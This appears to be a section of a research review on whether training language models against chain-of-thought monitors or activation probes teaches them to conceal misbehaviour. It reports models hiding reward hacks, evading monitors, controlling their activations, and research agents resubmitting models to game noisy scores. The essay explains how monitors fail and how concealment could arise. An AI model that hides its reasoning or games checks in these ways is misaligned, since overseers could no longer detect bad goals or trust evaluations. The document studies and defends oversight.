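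The researchers tested the framework on two tasks, in which a model either put a backdoor into code or tracked a series of coin flips. They chose rewards of all three kinds, classified them before training, and measured how well a monitor could follow the relevant reasoning after training. Monitoring got much worse with conflicting rewards and stayed good with the other two kinds. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments applied pressure without producing any obfuscation.

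By this definition, the same penalty conflicts with the task on problems that the coding model can pass only by cheating, but not on those it can solve honestly. The model that Baker and colleagues penalised could solve only some of its problems honestly, which may be why it both solved more problems and hid more of its cheating. A developer could use the framework to look for conflicts before training if they knew which problems the model could solve honestly.

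When the rewards conflict, the text that scores well doesn't describe the computation, so another monitor looking for the same property in that text is likely to fail too. A second chain-of-thought monitor is therefore a poor held-out check. The framework doesn't predict the same failure for a monitor that reads the model's actions, and whether it applies to probes is a separate question. The framework also assumes that the chain of thought starts out open and that the model needs it for the task, which wasn't true of the multiple-choice questions in the May 2026 study.

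### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Frontier developers have accidentally put some training pressure on their models' reasoning. An error in training Claude Mythos Preview exposed some of its reasoning to the reward code. Anthropic found that the error was confined to operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and maths environments. In some cases a preference model received the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

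*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier, much smaller error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also reached graders, apparently because staff were unsure whether to avoid this. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work. It suggests a simple test, in which a developer changes only the chain of thought in a random sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

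The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of its own graders had also received the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts at a task).

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't done much harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores the graders gave. The models' score on a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training, and retraining GPT-5.4 Instant didn't affect it. OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties they tested didn't change substantially.

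OpenAI showed Redwood Research the analysis before publication. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI and says that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident raised. The remaining concern is about rare effects. If the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only there, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its general monitorability score. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that training suppressed signs of misalignment in this way.

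Such an effect could matter even if it came from a tiny share of training. In this scenario, the grader punishes the model in 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer thinks it might have, those trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule this out either. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with those that didn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If the blind graders disagreed 3% of the time, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. OpenAI's other experiments tested different properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a habit of mentioning misaligned goals might change faster or slower than those.

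The monitorability score was a held-out check here, since the graders weren't designed to improve it. It was reasonably good evidence against a large, general loss of openness, but it could easily miss the loss of one rare kind of statement. The reviewer notes that a model affected in this way would probably still reveal harmful actions in its reasoning when it took them. The greater loss would be of early evidence that the model had bad goals.

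Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main source of pressure on the reasoning. In the article on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects this is mainly because pressure on outputs spreads to the reasoning, since Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between the two. The review of OpenAI's analysis adds that companies sometimes train new models on older models' outputs, so new models could inherit a habit of leaving things out. If so, a model's reasoning could become less revealing even if no grader ever sees the chain of thought.

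The newest models may be able to evade a monitor without having been trained against one. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which the models were instructed to do so, so it shows an ability rather than a habit learned from a penalty. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign that the models hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card, which Zvi quoted in November 2026.

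## Whether the chain-of-thought results carry over to activations

A July 2026 essay, which argues that Zvi's "most forbidden technique" is sometimes acceptable, supports treating probes differently from chain-of-thought monitors because probes are probably less likely to fail together. If a penalty moves part of a model's reasoning out of the text and into the activations, every monitor that reads the text loses that part at once. After a penalty from a probe, a developer can still use probes fitted to other data or at other layers, and can fit new ones. The essay adds that probe failures may be correlated too.

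Google has measured reasoning disappearing from the text in this way. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

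The argument is weaker when the model only rewords its reasoning, because the evidence is still in the text and a stronger monitor can find it, as the strong monitors did in the July 2026 coding study.

| | Chain-of-thought monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | What the model wrote | What the model computed at one layer |
| Where the evidence can go | Into the activations, out of reach of any text monitor | To another layer or encoding, where another probe may find it |
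| New check after training | Another reader of the same text | A new probe, if the developer has labels |
| Can a person check the evidence? | Yes, by reading it | Not directly |

The essay also argues that a probe penalty takes less away from human auditors than a chain-of-thought penalty does, because auditors rely on reading the chain of thought but could never read raw activations. But someone reading a chain of thought may notice misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, while a held-out probe detects only the property it was fitted to detect. So although probes are easier to replace than written reasoning, even several of them together check for fewer kinds of misbehaviour.

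A probe penalty also changes what the model writes, especially when the probe is part of the reward. The essay acknowledges this but describes the results so far as fairly benign. Models justified their hacks, admitted to them after submitting them, or filled the context with noise. Anyone reading the chain of thought could easily spot all of these, so this defence of training on probes depends on the chain of thought remaining informative.

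If a model learned to reason differently, its text and activations would probably change together, because it rereads its chain of thought as it writes. For example, if it stops writing "I will return the expected values," the activations on later tokens lose whatever that sentence contributed. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) found that when models' reasoning had not already deteriorated, rewarding them for informative reasoning helped both chain-of-thought monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. This suggests that a different change in reasoning could harm both, though the result doesn't show that a probe penalty would cause such a change.

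### Deliberate control of activations

A model that was never trained against a probe would need some control over its own activations to evade one. Anthropic tested for such control in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by asking Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the sentence and a vector representing the word.

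Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in positive or negative phrases had a much weaker effect or none. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its baseline by the last layer, so the model could hold the concept internally with almost no effect on its output.

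Hiding something is closer to the instruction not to think about a word, which most models followed poorly. They still represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. This may only show that naming a word in a prompt is enough to activate it, but a model hiding a hack would face a similar problem, since the tests and their expected values are in its prompt. More capable models were not clearly better at this, and the gap between the two instructions was typically larger in less capable models. The researchers used few prompt formats and caution that a word's vector may also represent other things.

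*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrowed neurofeedback from neuroscience, a method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral acts. Each sentence was labeled 1 or 0 depending on whether the model's activations on it were above or below the median along one direction. The model then had to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit task, it wrote its own sentence. In the implicit task, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed that sentence.

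They measured control with Cohen's d, which is the same quantity as d' but compares activations when the model imitates 1 with those when it imitates 0. Suppose a model achieves d = 2 on a deception probe, moving its activations one standard deviation each way from their usual value. If it used this control only when cheating, a probe's d' would drop from 3 to 2, and its AUC from 0.98 to 0.92. The probe would still be useful, although a fixed threshold would miss more cheating.

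Control was strongest along the direction of a linear probe for morality. It was weaker along directions in which activations vary little, and stronger in later layers and larger models. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control, and close to zero in early layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range.

The models could control only a small part of the activation space. Ji-An and colleagues compared the effect on the intended direction with the average effect on other directions, and estimated that the models could control between 32 and 128 dimensions. The smaller Llama model has 4,096 dimensions. This gives only limited reassurance, because a probe for a meaningful concept probably lies in the controllable part. The researchers suggest monitoring directions that models control less well, but a direction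 with little variation and no clear meaning may reveal little about misbehaviour.

Control was also imprecise. Prompts aimed at one direction moved activations along others, sometimes more than prompts aimed at those directions did. A model trying to evade one probe might therefore change a held-out probe's score too. But the researchers measured only the size of these side effects, so their results don't show whether that score would rise or fall.

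Anthropic's researchers object that, in both experiments, the activations may change only because the model is preparing to write text related in meaning to the label, since a prompt that asks a model to imitate a label also suggests writing such text. They tried to reduce this problem by telling the model to write only the given sentence.

Later studies have mostly tested whether models can report on their activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues injected concepts into models' activations and found that the models detected them at moderate rates, with no false alarms. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the neurofeedback task and found that altering a model's activations while keeping the text the same changed its reports. Neither result replicates the findings on control. The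 survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning models struggle to use information about their own processing for monitoring or control.

Models' weak deliberate control over their activations makes strategic concealment less likely in a model that has never trained against a probe. It is weaker evidence about habits learned in training, since the activations in Wong and colleagues' experiments shifted without any instruction to change them.

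### Control of written reasoning

Models have also been poor at controlling their written reasoning, but some are improving quickly. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) tested 13 frontier models with instructions such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final outputs. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by at most 4 percentage points.

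More recent figures are less reassuring. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reports scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Fine-tuning four open models on only 240 examples of following such instructions raised their average score on a separate set of tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%. According to Cheng, no current model as of October 2026 matched the control of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released before the benchmark existed.

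Low scores may also understate what models can do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that some models fail largely because they nearly always begin their reasoning with the same few words. Interventions targeting these openings raised average compliance by 34 to 41 points. Another model, GLM-5.2, scored 50% without them.

It is unclear how training affects this ability. Chen and colleagues found that control fell more than tenfold as one open model went through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-deployment tests, reports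 that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

The ability to leave things out matters more for concealment than the ability to change style, such as by writing in capitals. Van Deventer and colleagues found that these are largely separate skills. Across twelve models, scores on two omission tasks correlated at 0.74 with each other, but at −0.29 on average with scores on adding material or changing style. On one set of physics questions, models that were better at omission revealed less of their method in their reasoning, while models that were better at the other tasks revealed more. Other tests gave weaker or different patterns, and twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, a higher overall score needn't mean that a model has become better at hiding things.

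These percentages can't be compared directly with Cohen's d. But the neurofeedback results suggest a connection, because models controlled their activations much better when they could choose their own words. A model that gains control of its written reasoning probably also gains some control over a probe's readings on that text, so better control of the text is a warning sign for probes too.

### What a model has to keep readable

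A model's later layers can use a concept only if they can get it from the activations of earlier layers. If the model needs the concept for its task, training can change how the activations encode it but can't remove it without making the model worse at the task.

Written reasoning is under the same constraint only on tasks that the model can't do without writing. Chen and colleagues found that models had less control over their reasoning when they needed it to answer correctly. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models that predict text better can do more without a chain of thought, and OpenAI found the same. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning outside the text, but that reasoning still has to happen in the activations. This is the best support for the essay's claim that probes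 have an advantage.

However, a later layer can read encodings that a linear probe can't. In the earlier example, an activation a was +2 or −2 for cheating programs and +0.5 or −0.5 for honest ones, so a linear probe did no better than guessing. But a later layer can compute

max(0, a − 1) + max(0, −a − 1)

which is 1 for cheating programs and 0 for honest ones. If the layer writes this number back into the activations, a linear probe at that point will work. This is a reason to hold out probes at several layers. It may not be enough, because the model could combine the information with something else straight away and never store it separately.

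The constraint also does little for a probe fitted before training, because the later layers can adapt to a new encoding while the old probe stays the same. In the earlier toy example, the activations were (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose training swaps the first and third activations and the matching weights in all later layers. The model's outputs don't change, so a KL penalty on them would not discourage the swap. But the trained-against probe's output falls from 0.60 to 0.09 and the held-out probe's from 0.72 to 0.40, so both miss the cheating. A retrained probe would work as well as before. Real training is unlikely to produce such an exact swap, but the example shows why the constraint protects retrained probes better than frozen ones.

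Most importantly, the constraint applies only to information the model needs. To hardcode an answer, a coding model has to represent the values that the tests expect, but it doesn't have to represent hardcoding as deceptive or as something its developer would object to. A probe for hardcoding is therefore safer than a probe for deception. If a model conceals strategically, the layers that act on its belief about whether anyone is watching must also be able to read that belief, so a retrained probe for it might still work after a deception probe had failed. That probe would not catch a model that conceals out of habit.

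## How much a pass on a held-out probe should count

A held-out probe passes good models more often than bad ones, so a pass is some evidence that a model is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the probe separates good models from bad ones, how common good models were before the test, and how many attempts the developer made before one passed. Nobody has measured these quantities for current models, so the calculations below use invented numbers to show which quantities matter most.

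### Testing a model versus training it on the test

In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued on the Alignment Forum that checking models with a misalignment detector is a good idea even if training against the detector is hopeless. In his example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims the developer intended. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

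Suppose the developer adds a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott expects training to make a small change to models that would have been detectably misaligned, leaving them undetectably misaligned instead. If so, a model that passes has the same 10% chance of being aligned as any other. He admits that this is a guess about gradient descent.

The developer could instead save the test for the end of training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea from the list. If ten of 100 models are aligned, nine of those pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. MacDermott compares the two strategies to looking for a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence works well, but putting up a poster that offers a large reward for the translation attracts people who will look it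 up.

Aligned models may be rarer, however, and tests worse. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. MacDermott agrees that things look bleak if good tests are that hard to make. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop building AI or train against the detector.

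He adds that a few decent, independent tests could be as good as one very good test. This can work in theory, but it requires training many models. Suppose aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45% of the time. Passing seven independent tests would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%, but the developer would have to train about 118 models to get one that passed all seven.

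The calculation also assumes that each new idea succeeds or fails independently. One commenter expected ideas to succeed or fail together, since alignment in general may turn out to be easy or hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But every failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work, so a pass should count for less as more models are discarded. After nine failures, a model that passes has only a 21% chance of being aligned.

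### When some models have learned general concealment

In MacDermott's two extreme cases, training either doesn't involve the test or targets it directly. A developer who trains against one probe and holds out another is somewhere in between, because what the model learns from the first probe may also help it pass the second.

Let a be the share of models that are aligned, t the share of aligned models that pass the held-out probe, and f the share of ordinary misaligned models that pass. Suppose a share g of the misaligned models have learned general concealment and pass as often as aligned ones. Then

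P(aligned | pass) = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·[(1 − g)·f + g·t])

With MacDermott's numbers (a = 0.1, t = 0.9, f = 0.1) this simplifies to 1/(2 + 8g).

| Share of misaligned models that conceal (g) | Misaligned models that pass | Chance of alignment after a pass | Chance of alignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |

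The two views of what a model learns from training against a probe amount to different guesses about g. Even small values of g make a pass much weaker evidence of alignment. The chance of alignment after a pass falls from 50% to 42% if one misaligned model in 20 conceals, and to 25% if one in four does. A developer who thinks general concealment is unlikely but possible should therefore discount a pass quite heavily.

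Concealment weakens the evidence from a fail much less than the evidence from a pass. Even if half of the misaligned models conceal, a model that fails has only about a 2% chance of being aligned, because most failures still come from misaligned models that haven't learned to conceal. A held-out probe is therefore more useful for rejecting models than for approving them, provided the developer has ruled out representation drift as the cause of the failure.

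General concealment also limits how much extra tests can raise the chance that a model is aligned. Without concealment, a model that passed two independent tests of this quality would have a 90% chance of being aligned. If a quarter of misaligned models can hide their misalignment from both tests, the chance is 30%, and adding more tests that those models can also pass will never raise it above 31%. Going above that would take a test that catches those models, so there is reason to work on a different type of monitor before fitting an eighth or ninth probe.

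### Using the same test again

When a model fails, developers usually change a setting and try again rather than start over with an unrelated idea. Suppose a developer makes ten small variations of one training run, which are either all aligned or all misaligned. If they are all misaligned and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the held-out probe, at least one will pass 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

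| Variations tried | Chance that at least one misaligned variation passes | Chance of alignment, if at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

After 20 small variations on one idea, a pass on the held-out probe is worth hardly more than no test at all. This would not be true after 20 different ideas, because each new idea has its own chance of producing an aligned model, while a small variation mostly adds another chance of getting past the probe.

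The last column assumes that the developer knows only that at least one variation passed. Anyone who sees all the results can infer much more. Ten aligned variations would produce about nine passes, so a single pass out of ten is strong evidence of misalignment. A safety report that gives only the chosen model's score omits the nine failures, which are the most informative part of the results.

Statisticians have studied the same problem with held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 attributes that have no relation to the labels. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, and keeps an attribute only if it correlates with the label in the same direction in both sets. No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy on new data of this kind,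 but one built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out examples, because the analyst had used those examples to choose the attributes, even without fitting the classifier to them.

One remedy is to reveal less about the held-out data. With a method called Thresholdout, if the training and held-out scores agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they disagree, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. A second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers.

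A limit on alarms helps because it reduces the number of possible histories of earlier checks. Suppose a developer will stop using a probe at its second alarm. If the probe is still in use for a tenth check, the first nine produced either no alarm or exactly one, so there are only ten possible histories. Without the limit there are 2⁹, or 512. The earlier checks affect the developer's choices only through this history, so by Dwork and colleagues' argument, the tenth check is at most ten times as likely to mislead as a first check, instead of up to 512 times.

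These guarantees cover errors from a limited random sample of examples, but not a systematic blind spot. If a probe never flags programs that replace the test function, more examples and added noise won't fix that blind spot, and a developer who keeps whichever variation scores best may end up selecting for that hack.

Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than theory allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that an analyst could in principle overfit a test set substantially with relatively few queries. But when researchers collected new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found little or no overfitting from reuse, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Scores fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. *AI Competitions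 Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar finding from Kaggle, a machine learning contest site, where public leaderboard rankings closely matched rankings on private data.

One proposed explanation is that the models are similar. If ten variations make the same mistakes, they will all pass or all fail, so trying ten gives the developer barely more chances to pass than trying one. The table's assumption of independence is therefore pessimistic. But while an image classifier that scores well on a benchmark is usually good, a misaligned model with a good probe score may be no better than one with a bad score.

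Choosing by a validation score sometimes backfires. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed data from seven large studies in which researchers had tuned the settings of machine learning models. In about 60% of runs, tuning further on the validation score did no harm. In about 10%, the settings with the best validation score did worse on new data than the first settings tried. Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about small datasets, which deception probes usually have because labelled examples of a model's own deception are scarce. Earlier work they review found that reshuffling the validation data between trials helps. A developer could similarly run the probe on a fresh sample of labelled programs each time.

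Selection of this kind already happens in alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The agents tried to raise scores on a few benchmarks for each problem. The researchers point out that the winning score overstates how good the method is, because it was the best of about 150. They chose among the leading methods using a benchmark the agents never saw, and then treated that benchmark as a validation set. The final test used simulated conversations that had played no part in any choice.

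Some of the agents deliberately exploited noise in the scores. The researchers confirmed 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those attempts an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. A human developer who reruns a borderline check may do the same thing without meaning to cheat.

Raising a method's leaderboard score can also stop bringing real improvement. For deception, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1 in the simulated conversations, where lower is safer, while a method in the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. Prompt injection showed much the same pattern. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each problem, so they present this as an open question.

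### What to train on and what to hold out

MacDermott's argument might suggest holding out every good test. A reply on the same forum says this is wrong as a general rule, because training on a test changes two things at once. Bayes' rule in terms of odds makes this clear:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

Training against a probe usually lowers the first factor, the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate, but it may raise the second, the odds of alignment before the test. In MacDermott's example, the ratio is 9 and the odds are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose training against one probe teaches half of the misaligned models to evade the held-out probe too, so the ratio falls to 1.8. A pass still means a higher chance of alignment than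 it did without the training if the training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 36%. If the share reaches 40%, a model that passes has a 55% chance of being aligned.

It would also save a lot of money, because the developer would need an average of 1.5 runs to get a pass, compared with 5.6 if no probe enters training. In the reply's example, each run costs $10 billion, and few companies could afford to discard many. If a developer can afford only one run and must use the result whether or not it passes, the share of runs that produce aligned models matters much more than the quality of the test. Under the reply's proposal, developers would use good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad before committing to an expensive run.

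An April 2026 essay on LessWrong goes further in favour of training against monitors. It argues that if the monitors are strong and different enough, misbehaviour that all of them miss may be very hard for training to find, while good behaviour satisfies them all. Its author thinks holding out some monitors may be very important, but finds it plausible that a developer could train against all of them and be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour.

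Bronson Schoen replied that a held-out test is how the developer would find out which of these had happened. Schoen conceded that existing monitors may be too closely related for any of them to serve as one, but thought a developer who gives up on having a held-out test should acknowledge that the situation is desperate.

The formula mostly supports Schoen. Suppose training against all probes but one makes half of the models aligned, and a quarter of the rest hide their misalignment from the last probe. A model that passes that probe then has a 75% chance of being aligned. Training against that probe too would help only if it raised the share of aligned models from 50% to more than 75%, and the developer would have no probe left to check the result.

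Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for the essay's point about diversity. When agents tried to improve resistance to prompt injection on a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two related benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. When agents had several benchmarks to improve at once, the top method beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten problems. However, some of those unseen benchmarks were closely related to the ones the agents used; for power-seeking, the held-out test was a set of new games from the same collection. Unseen benchmarks also revealed the single-benchmark method's failure, so the result supports holding out a benchmark as much as it supports diversity.

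The essay and Schoen also disagree about which misbehaviour to train against. The essay favours training against careless work and reward hacking more than against scheming, since a company that catches its model scheming should probably not deploy it. Schoen worries that companies will optimise against the chain of thought to fix ordinary product problems, and so lose the evidence that would have exposed scheming. Probes carry a similar risk if training against reward hacking damages the detection of deception in general, which Nanda concedes is possible. In that case, keeping a deception probe's score out of training is not enough to make the probe held out by Kokotajlo's standard.

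Some ways of using a monitor's findings put less pressure on a model to hide its misbehaviour. The essay suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms and then training on a principle that rules it out, instead of penalising the flag. In another forum discussion, a commenter ranked ways of using a detector by how much pressure to hide they create. Putting the detector's score in the loss creates the most, followed by tuning the training recipe to improve the score, and then by working out what went wrong and fixing the cause. The commenter would build many detectors, train on almost none of them, tune on some, and reserve the best for raising the alarm.

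A developer can also train on probes and hold out tests of behaviour, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did. Its researchers fitted deception probes to examples in which a prompt told the model to lie, then tested the trained model on a different benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. For harmfulness, they used one set of prompts to choose the best saved version of the model and a separate set of 40 to test it under attack. These tests revealed evasion of the frozen probes. Holding out behavioural tests works well for misbehaviour that anyone can recognise in the output, but it helps less with a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

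### When to consult the held-out probe

Checks during training can catch a gradual decline, like the ones in the July 2026 coding study, before the developer wastes more compute. Early checks may also be more reliable. The reply to MacDermott argues that some tests are harder to fake early in training, when a misaligned model is not yet capable enough to get around them, and suggests that rejecting models early probably works better than waiting until the end. But each time developers check the probe, they have another opportunity to tune to it.

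The rule for combining checks matters more than the number of checks. Suppose a developer checks ten saved versions of a model, with the same pass rates as before and independent errors. If the developer releases any version that passes, a misaligned model gets through 65% of the time. If all ten versions must pass, a misaligned model almost never gets through, but an aligned model gets through only 35% of the time. Requiring seven passes out of ten would accept about 99% of aligned models and still reject nearly all misaligned ones. Real errors are not independent, because a blind spot that lets one version through will probably let the next one through too. Repeated checks would therefore help much less than these figures suggest. Fixing the rule before training would still prevent the developer from picking the most flattering check afterwards.

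How much a pass counts also depends on what the developer did after earlier alarms. If the developer abandons the whole approach, the next model is close to a fresh draw in MacDermott's sense. But if the developer goes back to an earlier version, changes one setting and continues until the alarm stops, the result is another small variation and should count as another attempt. Twenty such restarts could make a final pass nearly worthless as evidence, even though the probe's score never entered the loss.

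A developer can get early warnings without spoiling the final test by using two held-out probes, fitted to different data and preferably of different types. The developer consults the first during training and treats it as a validation set, as Chen and colleagues did with their unseen benchmark. The second stays unused until all training decisions are final. If both probes miss the same things, tuning to the first will weaken the second as well.

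A developer can also save versions of the model throughout the run and score them all with the second probe after training ends. The scores show when a decline began and whether it coincided with a change in the training recipe, and nobody can react to them during training. They come too late to help that run, but the developer can use them to guide the next one. In that case the probe has become part of the tuning process, and the next run needs a new probe.
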